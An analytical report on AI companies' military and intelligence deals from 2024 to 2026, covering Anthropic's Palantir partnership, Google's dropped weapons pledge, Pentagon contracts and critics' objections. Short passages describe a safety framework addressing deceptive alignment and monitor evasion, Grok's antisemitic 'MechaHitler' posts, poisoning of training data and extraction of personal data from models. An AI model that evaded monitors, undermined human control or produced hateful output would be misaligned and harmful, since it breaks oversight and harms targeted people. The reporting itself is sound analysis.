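One sceptic on the thread noted that the Palantir announcement did not limit the deal to intelligence analysis. The sceptic pointed out that American defence agencies run disinformation campaigns, including one against vaccines in the Philippines, and argued that Anthropic should publish any promises it had obtained that nobody would use Claude in that way.

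After checking inside the company, a second Anthropic employee replied that the Palantir partnership was subject to the June terms, which were public on Anthropic's website, so the bans on disinformation and weapons still applied. This is good evidence about the contract, and it corrects the impression that the press release leaves.

It did not satisfy the sceptic, who called the support page a carefully worded non-denial. The page introduces foreign intelligence analysis with the words "for example", which does not rule out other exceptions. The more natural reading favours the employee, because Anthropic went on to write that all its other restrictions remained. But the sceptic had found a real gap, because Anthropic had not promised to publish every exception it granted, and a reader of the website could not tell whether some other agency had a different contract.

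The sceptic also doubted that Anthropic could enforce its contract. American law forbade the intelligence agencies to spy on their own population, but the documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that they had done so anyway. Facebook's rules against disinformation had not stopped American agencies from running campaigns on the platform. The sceptic argued that if Claude was used only on classified systems that Anthropic's staff could not inspect, a contract gave little reason to expect the agencies to stay within it when something important was at stake. The sceptic wanted a few Anthropic employees to be able to see how agencies used the models in practice. In another thread on Hubinger's page, where he had asked what Anthropic should do differently, someone similarly suggested that the company publish a list of all exceptions and write contracts that let it verify classified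 use.

An EA Forum user who shared the news of the deal argued that Anthropic could not guarantee anything by policy, because Claude would run on Amazon's machines, which Anthropic neither controls nor can inspect. The user also said that judging agencies by their willingness to talk was lip service until the company had a proven way of doing it.

These critics had no evidence that any agency had broken the terms, and the Anthropic employee offered none that the agencies were following them. Neither side could easily have obtained such evidence from a classified system. Anthropic's published restrictions were more specific than the usage policy OpenAI had adopted in January, but in both cases the public had to trust the company to enforce its own rules, and Anthropic's ability to do so was open to question.

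A different commenter thought people should not rely on usage policies at all, because they are not commitments. The commenter warned that Anthropic would probably allow weapons development if it became highly profitable, and that nobody should then treat the change as a broken promise. Samin had made the same point about usage policies in February to defend OpenAI against PauseAI.

Later events support part of the warning. In October 2025 Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported, from a single unnamed source, that Anthropic planned to let the Defense Department and other national security customers use Claude to conduct cyber operations with a human involved. Until then they had used it only for tasks like analysing cyber threats. According to the source, AI had become capable and reliable enough to allow this safely. The plan may not have crossed a line from 2024, since cyber operations are not necessarily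 "malicious", but it shows the company moving its limits as its view of the technology changed.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* now states explicitly that the company may sign contracts with certain government customers that tailor the restrictions to their mission and legal powers, if it judges the safeguards adequate, a judgement it makes alone. The commenter's prediction has been less accurate on weapons, since Anthropic refused in 2026 to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons, even with a valuable contract at risk.

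### What the government would have done instead

Hubinger's case depends on the claim that nobody could have kept AI from the government. One supporter thought opponents of the deal imagined that without it the government would have no language models. The supporter considered it far more likely that the government would start its own programme on the large computer clusters of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications.

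Someone replied that it might be better for the NSA to build the model than for a company to do it. They argued that the NSA would not sell its model to countries like Saudi Arabia and could do more than a company to stop staff from leaving with what they knew. They added that most people in San Francisco already regard work for the NSA as morally grey at best, and that if the NSA built the model, Anthropic would not be telling everyone that such work was fine.

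Tao Lin thought the deal was probably good but disagreed that blocking the government was hopeless. Bureaucracy holds up many military projects, and established contractors might have won exclusive deals that delayed American military AI by two years or more. Such a delay would be valuable to people who believe powerful AI is only a few years away. But Lin's scenario depends on slow contractors shutting out fast ones, which was not happening by November 2024.

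Without Claude, the agencies would most likely have used another company's model, perhaps a somewhat worse one, on the same Palantir platform, rather than going without language models or relying on an NSA programme. Palantir had already arranged to offer Microsoft's models to the same customers, and Meta had opened Llama to them three days before Anthropic's announcement.

This supports Hubinger's view that the government would get AI anyway. It also makes Anthropic's decision less important than either side of the thread assumed. Because agencies could choose among several suppliers, Anthropic alone could not have denied them the capability, and its bans could do little to restrain them. An analyst who may not use Claude for some task can try a different model, so stricter terms at one supplier protect people only if the other suppliers have them too. Disarmament groups draw the same conclusion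 about companies in general, which is a large part of why they want legal rules.

The argument about moral inhibitions still holds. If a company known for its caution treats classified defence work as normal, its competitors' staff will find it harder to object, whichever model the agencies end up using. Nobody measured how large that effect was.

### A convenient opinion?

Stephen Fowler found Hubinger's explanation "overly convenient". He wrote that Hubinger, faced with evidence that might have lowered his opinion of his employer, had adopted beliefs that happened to keep his job safe. Fowler asked how long Hubinger had spent studying the good and bad effects of American intelligence work before deciding that helping it seemed fine, and what future event would make him call the partnership a mistake. As an example, Fowler imagined a pro-American despot torturing tens of thousands of union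 activists and their families to death, using a list of union sympathisers that US intelligence had compiled with Claude's help.

The comment had a score of zero in an archived copy of the thread, and Fowler later conceded that its opening had been too confrontational. Ben Pace, another commenter, objected that people at companies that risk causing human extinction should feel able to discuss criticism in public, and that Fowler was asking Hubinger to do too much work before expressing a view. Pace, who was himself critical of Anthropic, said its leaders had almost never publicly debated serious critics about why they were growing rich by building minds that might kill everyone. He therefore did not expect them or their staff to defend "far less risky behavior like working with the US military" to a high standard. Fowler replied that Hubinger's post had justified only Anthropic's work with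 the military, and that LessWrong should expect good arguments from anyone.

Fowler was right that Hubinger had a reason to approve of the deal, as Hubinger himself had said in his first line. But Hubinger's job cannot fully explain his opinion, because the frequent critic of Anthropic held much the same one. The question about what would change his mind was a more useful challenge, because Hubinger had mentioned lines that a company should hesitate to cross, and an answer would have told readers where he thought they were.

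Pace's remark also reveals a difference in priorities. Someone who believes that a company may be building a machine that ends humanity would see a contract to analyse intelligence as a minor offence, and would think that anyone treating it as the main scandal had missed the more serious accusation. A disarmament campaigner would rank the two the other way round, because military AI already helps armies choose targets, while AI that could cause human extinction does not exist.

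### Criticism elsewhere, and the twelve organisations

The EA Forum user who raised the question of Amazon's hardware also disputed what Anthropic meant by safety. The user wrote that armies already used AI to generate targets faster than people can, seemingly without much oversight, and that Palantir's technology probably let police forces blame software for racist policing. The user concluded that Anthropic was trying to prevent only *unintended* harm from AI. This is a roughly accurate description of alignment research, which aims to make systems do what their operators want and does not protect people the operators want to hurt.

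Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's AI ethics team, belongs to neither the disarmament nor the AI safety movement and has long criticised the preoccupation with extinction. In a post on X that Ars Technica quoted, she remarked sarcastically on how much Anthropic cared about "existential risks to humanity". Her judgement of the company was nearly the same as the EA Forum user's, although their views of extinction were very different.

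The 2025 EA Forum essay made the case at greater length. Its author, who wanted AI companies to stop racing, argued that a company committed to safety must never build systems that people use to kill. The author considered language models particularly dangerous because their training data contain a lot of personal information, which makes them suited to investigating individuals as possible targets. The author also asked whether Amazon would have invested another $4 billion in Anthropic later in November 2024 if Anthropic had refused to host models for the military on Amazon's cloud. The author had no evidence that the investment depended on this, and Amazon was already Anthropic's largest investor.

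No statement on the Palantir deal was found from any of the twelve organisations in November and December 2024. How they reacted to the Meta and Anduril deals is an open question.

PauseAI had organised a protest in February when OpenAI only deleted a ban on military use, but no PauseAI protest has come to light over the deal that put Claude on a secret military network. This may be partly because OpenAI had acted quietly, whereas Anthropic had published its exceptions in June.

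80,000 Hours was drawn into the dispute only through its job listings. The 2025 essay criticised it for still recommending Anthropic as an employer despite the company's military work. The author later added a correction saying that the job board listed only Anthropic jobs with at least a vague connection to safety or alignment.

Among the disarmament groups, Stop Killer Robots did comment on Anthropic, but only in February 2025, when it was responding to Google.

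## February 2025: Google drops its pledge on weapons and surveillance

On 4 February 2025 Google deleted its 2018 list of AI applications it would not pursue. The list ruled out weapons, and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, presented new principles the same day in *Responsible AI*, a blog post about Google's work in 2024. They wrote that Google was "updating" its principles but did not mention the list. When the news agency AFP asked about the change, a spokesperson pointed to the post, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025).

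Stop Killer Robots and some others date the change to 5 February, probably because of time zones. SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) was updated at 21:25 Eastern time on 4 February, when it was already 5 February in Europe.

### What Google removed

| Google would not pursue (2018 to February 2025) | What Google now says on the same point |
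|---|---|
| Technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweigh the risks | It will assess whether the benefits "substantially outweigh potential risks" |
| Weapons, and other technologies whose principal purpose or implementation is to injure people or directly help to do so | Nothing specific |
| Surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms | Nothing specific |
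| Technologies whose purpose violates widely accepted principles of international law and human rights | Its work will "stay consistent with" those principles |

The first of the four old items was a balancing test, which Google kept. The other three were flat exclusions. Google dropped them, so a weapons project now goes through the same balancing test as any other project. Google also said it would consider whether a project needs custom research or relies on widely available general-purpose technology. It did not say which it would prefer, but the obvious reading is that selling an army access to Gemini raises fewer questions than building it a targeting system.

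One clause in the new principles comes close to the old list. In it, Google promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" so that its work aligns with the user's goals, social responsibility, and international law and human rights. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' published terms, still had this wording on record in July 2026. *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, called the new reference to human rights "almost meaningless". That is a little harsh, because Hassabis and Manyika also wrote that Google's work would stay consistent with international law and human rights. But the clause lists the user's goals and human rights in no order of priority, and the two can conflict when the user is an army.

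The 2024 edition of Google's *AI Principles* said below the list that the list "may evolve" as the company's experience deepened. Few readers would have taken that to mean the list might disappear. In 2018 Google had called the principles "concrete standards" that would govern its research and business decisions. *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (2026) still describes them as the company's "north star".

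### The reasons Hassabis and Manyika gave

Hassabis and Manyika gave two main reasons. One was that AI had changed since 2018 from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology that billions of people use. The other was that the G7, the International Organization for Standardization and several democracies had published frameworks for developing AI safely, so companies and governments could increasingly rely on common standards.

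The other reason was geopolitical. They saw a "global competition" for leadership in AI and believed that democracies should lead. They wanted companies and governments that share democratic values to build AI that "supports national security". Kent Walker, Google's chief legal officer, also defended the change at a staff meeting, where executives answered more than 190 questions on this and other subjects. "A lot has changed since 2018," Walker said, according to HR Grapevine (2025), adding that it was good for society that Google had a role in such conversations.

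The appeal to common standards is weak for military AI. The NYU centre pointed out that the EU's AI Act, the best-known binding law on AI, excludes military applications. The centre added that humanitarian law still applies to any use of force, but doubted that current models could tell civilians from combatants, as that law requires.

The argument about democracies is stronger, at least for weapons. Someone who thinks democratic armies will need the best AI to deter authoritarian ones has a reason to drop a ban on helping them. But the argument does not explain why Google needed to drop the surveillance item, which ruled out only surveillance that violates international norms. A government committed to "freedom, equality, and respect for human rights" should not ask for that. Hassabis and Manyika also did not say how to tell which governments share those values.

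AFP noted that the change came a few weeks after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attended Donald Trump's inauguration. Trump had just rescinded Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety. There is no evidence that Google acted to please the new administration. Commercial reasons would have been enough, since three of Google's competitors had already opened their models to American defence or intelligence agencies in 2024. In Computer Weekly's *Google drops pledge not to develop AI weapons*, Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, called the decision "not at all surprising" because Google already sold cloud services to the US military. She was more worried that Google felt able to announce it without fearing much backlash.

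For Hassabis the post was also a personal reversal. According to TIME, when Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the lab's leaders obtained a promise that its technology would not be used for military or surveillance purposes. In 2018 Hassabis signed the Future of Life Institute's pledge against lethal autonomous weapons. The new principles do not contradict that pledge, because Google has not said it will build such weapons, but they abandon a much wider commitment.

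### The safety framework published the same day

The blog post in which Google changed its principles also announced a new version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's rules for severe risks from its most capable models. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) presents the new version as a step towards more careful development, so Google tightened its rules on catastrophic risk on the same day that it loosened its rules on weapons.

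The framework sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, called critical capability levels, and Google regularly tests whether its models are getting close to one. A model would reach one threshold if it cut the cost of high-impact cyberattacks to a tenth or less. Others cover help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and the ability to speed up AI research. If a model reaches a threshold, Google is supposed to apply safeguards, and it may pause development or release until it has adequate ones.

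Google made three main changes to the first version, which dated from May 2024:

- It recommended a level of security for each threshold, to stop thieves from copying the model. The levels come from a scale by the research organisation RAND. Weapons and cyber thresholds get level 2, and a model that could fully automate AI research gets level 4.
- Before general release of a model that has reached a misuse threshold, staff must write a safety case, an argument that outsiders could in principle assess, and a governance body must approve it.
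- It added a section on deceptive alignment, the risk that an AI system deliberately undermines human control. The first safeguard is an automated monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. For models that could evade such a monitor, Google said only that it was researching what to do.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) does not fill the gap left by the dropped pledge. It defines misuse as "threat actors" using a model's dangerous abilities, and that term does not naturally describe an army with a contract. Its approval step applies only to general release, defined as public deployment without significant restrictions on users or uses, so a special version for one military customer would seem to fall outside it. Such a customer could still contribute to catastrophic risk, for instance by using a model for cyberattacks, and the framework would then cover the ability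 but perhaps not the deployment.

Like the old list, the framework is a voluntary promise. Google wrote that it might change its approach, and that its decision to adopt the protocols could depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

### Which change safety writers discussed

On the morning of 4 February, Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) covered the framework using interviews with two Google DeepMind officials and did not mention weapons or surveillance. Its reporter thought deceptive models were "nothing to lose sleep over". The article may have come out too early to mention the dropped pledge, since reports on the pledge date from that evening or later.

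Writers on LessWrong examined the framework closely that week. Some welcomed its new section on deceptive alignment but thought the recommended security was too weak for models that could automate AI research. One objected that a commitment that depends on what competitors do is hardly a commitment. They did not discuss the weapons pledge there, though they may have written about it elsewhere.

Later in the year MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* criticised five company documents, including Google DeepMind's. MIRI argued that the companies had no adequate strategy for catastrophic risk, that their safeguards left dangerous gaps and that their communications hid the hardest problems. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* traces Google's framework through new versions in September 2025 and April 2026, and mainly criticises Google for still relying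 on its own judgement with little accountability to outsiders.

No statement on the pledge was found from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the safety organisation with the longest record on autonomous weapons. In FLI's newsletter archive, the short summaries of the two March 2025 editions mention the AI summit in Paris, a film about AI replacing workers and an item called "Slaughterbots: A treaty on the horizon", but not Google. The last item suggests that FLI was still working on weapons that month. The summaries are weak evidence that FLI was silent about Google, because it also runs a separate monthly newsletter on autonomous weapons, where a comment is more likely to have appeared. It is unclear whether the other six AI safety organisations commented on the pledge.

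On this evidence, safety writers paid more attention to the framework than to the pledge, which is unsurprising because the framework deals with the risks they work on. But they also had reason to care about the pledge, because Google introduced the framework as a way to deploy AI "consistent with our AI Principles" and had just shown that it could delete the firmest part of those principles in a day. PauseAI had made much the same argument against OpenAI a year earlier.

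### What the campaigners objected to

Three of the five disarmament groups criticised the change in February: Human Rights Watch in *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons*, Amnesty International in *Google's Shameful Decision to Reverse its Ban on AI for Weapons* (2025), and Stop Killer Robots in an untitled post. It is unclear whether ICRAC or Article 36 commented. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American privacy and civil liberties group that is not one of the twelve, also objected, in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025).

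| Group | Harms it named | Evidence it cited | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop Killer Robots | Loss of human control, escalation, hacking, an arms race that makes war more likely | Lavender and Habsora, used by the Israeli military in Gaza | International law on AI in weapons; offered to support tech workers who resist |
| Human Rights Watch | Civilian deaths from faulty data and calculations; nobody clearly accountable | No particular case | Enforceable law, and respect for human rights by all companies |
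| Amnesty International | Mass surveillance, drone strikes, software that speeds up the decision to kill | Its own research on facial recognition and on Google's business model | Google to reverse the change, and binding rules from states |
| EPIC | Harm to civilians in airstrikes; threats to privacy and civil rights | "Extensive evidence", without a named case | Google to honour its earlier commitments |

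Amnesty gave the most concrete list of harms. Its researcher Matt Mahmoudi warned that Google could now sell products that power "semi-automated signature strikes", meaning attacks on people whose behaviour fits a pattern but whose identities the attackers may not know. He also mentioned software that generates targets. Both examples could describe decision-support software as easily as autonomous weapons. Amnesty treated weapons and surveillance as parts of one problem, because surveillance supplies the data such software uses to pick people out.

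Only Stop Killer Robots named particular systems already used in war, Lavender and Habsora. It did not claim that Google had helped to build them, but argued that the decisions by Google and three other developers made similar systems more likely. That is plausible, but the two systems also show that an army can acquire targeting software without Google changing its principles.

Human Rights Watch overstated both the old rule and the new one. It described the old principles as excluding AI whose primary purpose is surveillance, whereas Google had excluded only surveillance that violates international norms. In its headline, it wrote of Google's "willingness to develop AI for weapons", but Google had written about national security and had not mentioned weapons. It is reasonable to infer that willingness, since a company with no interest in weapons work would have had little reason to delete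 the ban. Google did not confirm it, and did not answer when Computer Weekly asked whether it would set any limits on its national security work.

### Restoring a promise or passing a law

EPIC addressed its request to Google, while Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots focused on the need for regulation. Human Rights Watch argued that if Google could abandon its own list so suddenly, voluntary guidelines are "not a substitute for regulation and enforceable law". Stop Killer Robots wanted the decision to push political leaders into making international rules. Amnesty asked both Google and governments to act.

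A restored pledge would bind only Google, while a law could bind every supplier and, if it were a treaty, the armies themselves. A law would also give people outside the company a way to enforce it, which they did not have when Google deleted its list and they could only complain.

Restoring the pledge would not have achieved much by itself. In 2024, while the pledge was still in force, TIME reported that Google had bundled DeepMind's technology into its cloud software and sold it to governments and militaries, including Israel's defence ministry. The pledge did not forbid such sales, and its weapons clause was too narrow to clearly cover a general-purpose model.

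There is still a case for asking Google to restore its list, because it could do so quickly and a law may be a long way off. The Geneva talks had not yet produced a treaty, and one limited to autonomous weapons would not cover the decision-support systems that Stop Killer Robots cited.

Human Rights Watch argued for a law but also gave another reason to want the list back. It was unsure how far Google had followed the old principles, but workers had at least been able to cite them when they objected to a project. Google workers and Palestinian activists did so in September 2022, when they called on the company to leave Project Nimbus, a contract to supply cloud computing and AI tools to the Israeli government. Google replied that the contract was for everyday work in areas such as finance, healthcare and education. Amnesty's demand for both a pledge and a law makes the most sense in these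 circumstances, because employees can use a pledge before a law exists, and asking for one does not rule out asking for the other.

### Opposition among Google DeepMind staff

In 2024, while the pledge was still in place, nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, about 5% of the staff, signed a letter dated 16 May. They wrote that any involvement with armies and weapons makers damaged DeepMind's position as a leader in ethical AI and went against Google's AI principles. They named no army and said the letter was not about "the geopolitics of any particular conflict". But it linked to TIME's report on Google's contract with Israel's defence ministry, and to reports that the Israeli military used AI for mass surveillance and to choose bombing targets in Gaza.

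The signatories asked DeepMind's leaders to investigate whether militaries and weapons manufacturers were using Google's cloud, to cut off military users' access to DeepMind technology, and to set up a body to keep such customers out in future. DeepMind once had a similar body, an independent ethics board that its leaders hoped would govern the technology, but it met only once before Google replaced it with the companywide AI principles. DeepMind's leaders failed to win more autonomy in 2021, and in 2023 Google merged the laboratory with its other AI team. "I do think this isn't really our decision any more," one employee told TIME.

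Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, answered the letter at a staff meeting in June 2024. According to notes that TIME saw, Ibrahim said that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weaponry or mass surveillance, and that Google's terms of service and acceptable use policy legally bound cloud customers. The policy forbids using Google's products for violence that can cause death or serious injury. But several Google workers told TIME that, for privacy reasons, the company sees little of what government customers do on its systems, so it may not be able to tell whether they are breaking the policy.

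Google also repeated that Nimbus was not aimed at "highly sensitive, classified, or military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence services". One signatory called this "so specifically unspecific that we are all none the wiser". By August Google had met none of the three demands, four people with knowledge of the matter told TIME. Eight months after Ibrahim's assurance, Google deleted its written commitment to the same effect.

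By April 2025 about 300 DeepMind employees in London were trying to join the Communication Workers Union (CWU), according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Hundreds of Google DeepMind employees trying to obstruct technology deals with Israel* (2025), which summarised a Financial Times report. A union gives workers legal standing that a petition lacks, because British law has a procedure for compelling an employer to recognise a union. It also does not depend on the company's principles, which staff had cited against military work in 2024 but no longer could.

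The union drive took another year to produce a formal request for recognition. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, reported that, by the union's account, 98% of the CWU members at DeepMind who voted had backed the request. Recognition would cover around 1,000 staff. Google pointed out that employees generally had not voted. The workers wanted an end to the Israeli and American militaries' use of Google's AI, an independent ethics body, the right to refuse work on moral grounds and the return of the 2018 pledge.

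By then Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks, and other staff had signed open letters against military work. Current and former employees told Nolan that layoffs, cost-cutting and spending on AI had left staff with less bargaining power than they had during Project Maven. One DeepMind researcher thought that power had never been very direct and had come from making controversial projects too costly to continue.

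On 20 May 2026 Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily but offered to meet through ACAS, Britain's public conciliation service, according to Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*. The CWU welcomed the offer, but Google had not restored the pledge.

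## June to December 2025: Pentagon contracts for four AI companies

The Pentagon announced an agreement with OpenAI on 16 June 2025 and agreements with Anthropic, Google and xAI on 14 July. Each had a ceiling of $200 million, the figure in most headlines, but the Pentagon initially committed only about 1% of that.

### What the Pentagon bought

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which brings AI into use across the department, awarded the contracts. It wanted the companies to help it develop "agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas" (CDAO, 2025). An AI agent carries out tasks as well as answering questions. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* gave the example of an agent booking a hotel with your credit card, where a chatbot could only recommend one. The military had already tried agents on staff work.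 It severely restricted, but did not completely prohibit, projects that would let software use lethal force without human authorisation.

The companies mostly described non-combat work. OpenAI mentioned analysing purchasing data and supporting cyber defence, according to *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work* (GovConWire). Anthropic planned to build prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data", meaning Claude would be trained further on the department's own material, and to help anticipate how adversaries might use AI. Google would supply its AI chips and a tool that lets agents search a customer's applications (Bowden, 2025, *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts*). xAI promised custom models for national security. Anthropic justified its agreement by arguing that democracies must keep their technological lead to protect against authoritarian misuse, much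 as Google's leaders had argued in February.

All four deals were prototype "other transaction agreements". Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* describes these as binding agreements that fund research and prototypes but are not subject to all the regulations that govern ordinary contracts. They are quick to sign, but one expert told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) that they are also a perfect way to arrange sweetheart deals, and xAI soon came under that suspicion.

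A ceiling is the most the Pentagon may spend under an agreement, and it can spend less. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012* shows that the Pentagon obligated, or legally committed, $1,999,998 to OpenAI at signing. The record, last modified on 31 March 2026, still showed a total of about $2 million, although the end date had moved from June 2026 to June 2027. Anthropic received the same amount, according to HigherGov's *HQ08832590014*, and so did Google, according to EnvZone's *Google Public Sector Lands $200M DOD Contract to Develop Frontier AI* (2025). The fourth award went to AIQ Phase, which is presumably xAI's contracting arm.

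The four companies together were guaranteed just under $8 million. Palantir and Anduril each earned more than $900 million in defence revenue in 2025, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York. OpenAI's annualised revenue was already $10 billion that June, so $2 million was trivial to it, and the agreements were worth more as a way into the Pentagon.

### Prototypes or weapons?

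None of the announcements described a weapon. More than a year later, a freedom of information lawsuit produced over 400 heavily redacted pages of contract documents, on which The Intercept based *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The contracts called for prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", with uses ranging from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting". The Pentagon hoped to refine the companies' models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems".

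Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military AI, told The Intercept that the terms had engineers working "in lockstep" with the Pentagon on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. The published wording doesn't quite establish that, because "autonomous systems" covers a driverless supply truck as well as an armed drone, and the government redacted the descriptions of items it later added to the contracts. But the documents do show that the Pentagon was buying more than office software. Most of the work they describe would fall under decision support.

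Under the contracts, the companies could also receive briefings on military operations and threats. In return, they would comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, run seminars and join tabletop exercises, which simulate real situations. In two of the documents, the Pentagon asked OpenAI to minimise how often its models refused military requests. Both parties said that these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract had no such term.

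In its July announcement, CDAO also said that it was giving commanders and headquarters staff access to commercial models through an Army system, and that it had embedded AI models in the department's data platforms, including Palantir's Maven Smart System, which is used to identify targets. CDAO did not name the models in Maven or say what they did there, but the announcement suggests that general-purpose AI was reaching a targeting platform while the prototype work was only beginning.

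In December the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a general chatbot platform for its staff, with Google's Gemini as the first model. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, then announced that Grok would join it. Senator Ossoff's office (2026) published a February letter opposing Grok's addition. The platform probably mattered more to most soldiers and officials than the prototypes did, because it made a chatbot part of everyday work, while a $2 million agreement pays for a few experiments.

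### Grok and the objections to xAI

On 8 July 2025, six days before the awards and shortly after xAI updated the model, Grok posted a stream of antisemitic messages on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Mathews (2025), in *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*, noted that Musk had spent the first half of the year cutting other companies' government contracts as head of the Department of Government Efficiency.

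Senator Elizabeth Warren took up both points in a letter to Hegseth, which her office summarised in *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract* (2025). The letter cited a former Pentagon contracting official who said that the xAI deal "came out of nowhere" when other companies had been under consideration for months. Warren asked whether Musk had received undue consideration, what xAI would do for the department and who would answer for any failures. She also worried about Musk's access to sensitive data. Her complaint was about the choice of xAI as a supplier. The summary includes no objection to the other three awards, and it lists "procuring the best tools" among Hegseth's duties.

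On 28 August more than 30 groups asked the White House budget office to keep Grok out of the federal government. Their letter, Public Citizen's *Coalition Urges OMB to Block Federal Adoption of xAI’s Grok*, relied on Donald Trump's own order against "woke AI", which requires federal models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Axios (2025) pointed out that most of the signatories opposed many of Trump's policies, so relying on his order was a tactical choice. The groups cited Grok's remarks about the Holocaust and "white genocide", and xAI's failure to publish any safety testing.

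The letter's passage on the missing safety tests quoted unnamed industry experts who had called xAI's conduct "reckless" and "completely irresponsible". The experts were Samuel Marks of Anthropic and Boaz Barak of OpenAI, safety researchers whose employers held the same Pentagon award. They were criticising xAI for releasing a powerful model without documenting its tests, and neither remark concerned the military.

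Public Citizen also argued more broadly that the government should trust no language model until Congress passes strong regulation. Taken literally, that would have ruled out all four agreements. But the group's concerns were accuracy, accountability and civil rights, and its letter does not mention weapons or targeting.

The coalition wrote again in October, after the government's purchasing agency offered Grok to every federal agency for 42 cents each until March 2027. Its letter, Public Citizen's *OMB Urged (Again) to Suspend Federal Use of Grok AI*, quoted Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, who had told senators that the examples of Grok's output they gave him "obviously aren't truth seeking and accurate". Hegseth still went on to put Grok on the Pentagon's network.

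None of the twelve organisations signed either letter. EPIC, which had criticised Google in February, signed both, as did the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded. No statement on the 2025 awards from Stop Killer Robots or Human Rights Watch has been found, and it is unclear whether the other three disarmament groups or any of the seven AI safety organisations commented that year. The disarmament side did address the subject in June 2026, when Amnesty published a *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026), which asked companies to stop supplying AI for "the military kill chain". The statement named Google's prototype contract, according to JURIST's *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards* (2026).

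One possible reason for the missing statements is that the awards did not change any company's published rules. In February campaigners could point to a promise that Google had deleted, but in July they had only four brief announcements about prototypes to respond to, and the contracts stayed secret for another year.

### Objections from safety engineers

Criticism that applied to all four companies came mainly from people who test military systems. In DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, Heidy Khlaaf, by then chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argued that the awards had come too quickly for proper testing and risk assessment. She thought the commercial models would probably fail the standards for critical military systems. She also saw the Grok episode differently from Warren, as a sign of a weakness in every supplier's models.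 xAI had changed Grok's output by changing its standing instructions, and she argued that an adversary who gained access could do the same.

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first head of the Pentagon's joint AI centre, was less hostile. He was happy for staff to experiment, but wanted evidence that a model was safe before anyone used it in operations. He thought the Pentagon should have said plainly that it would work with the companies on testing. He also asked whether the Pentagon had obtained the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which would let the government examine the models much more thoroughly. Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it does not share its weights.

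The Pentagon replied that it would assess the models' risks during the prototype work. That is a fair answer for prototypes, which are built to find out whether something works, but a poorer one for the models that CDAO was already giving to commanders and embedding in the Maven Smart System. Khlaaf also doubted that experiments were harmless. If the military fine-tunes a model on sensitive data, outsiders may be able to extract some of it from the model's answers. Small errors in routine paperwork can also carry over into intelligence and then affect decisions about force.

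Anthropic defended Claude's record by citing an international certificate for AI management and two public rankings. It used one of the rankings, MASK, as evidence that Claude was the model least likely to hallucinate. But MASK, which the Center for AI Safety helped to develop, tests whether a model will contradict its own stated beliefs under pressure. It was designed to measure that kind of honesty separately from accuracy, so a model that sincerely reports a false address can still score well. MASK is a useful test, but it is weak evidence of how often Claude would give an intelligence analyst false information.

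### *Mind the Gap*: surveillance and targeting

Khlaaf had been developing this argument since her comments on OpenAI's policy in January 2024. She wrote *Mind the Gap* (2024) with Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the encrypted messaging service Signal. The paper argues against building military systems on foundation models, its term for general-purpose models.

The paper first argues that policymakers distorted the debate by asking mainly whether AI could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and by writing rules to match. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order told developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological. Others proposed limits on publishing model weights. According to the paper, almost no model had reached the first threshold, and a smaller model tuned for one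 military task can be more effective at it than a giant one. Armies could therefore use AI to find people to attack without being covered by these rules.

The three authors worry most about the use of AI to find people, which militaries call ISTAR (intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance). Israel was already using Lavender and Habsora (which the authors call Gospel) for this in Gaza. The authors argue that foundation models will spread the same ability because companies train them on huge quantities of personal information. Attackers can recover some of that information by questioning a model, even without its weights. Such a model could then connect data gathered for advertising with a list of targets.

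The paper also argues that commercial models make armies easier to attack. Anyone can plant text on the web that developers will later use for training, and nobody can trace all the data and labour that went into a model, although military systems normally have to be traceable in this way. The paper quotes the US Navy's chief information officer, who wrote that commercial models have "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operations. It concludes that it may be necessary to separate military AI from commercial models, and that developers should keep personal data out of training.

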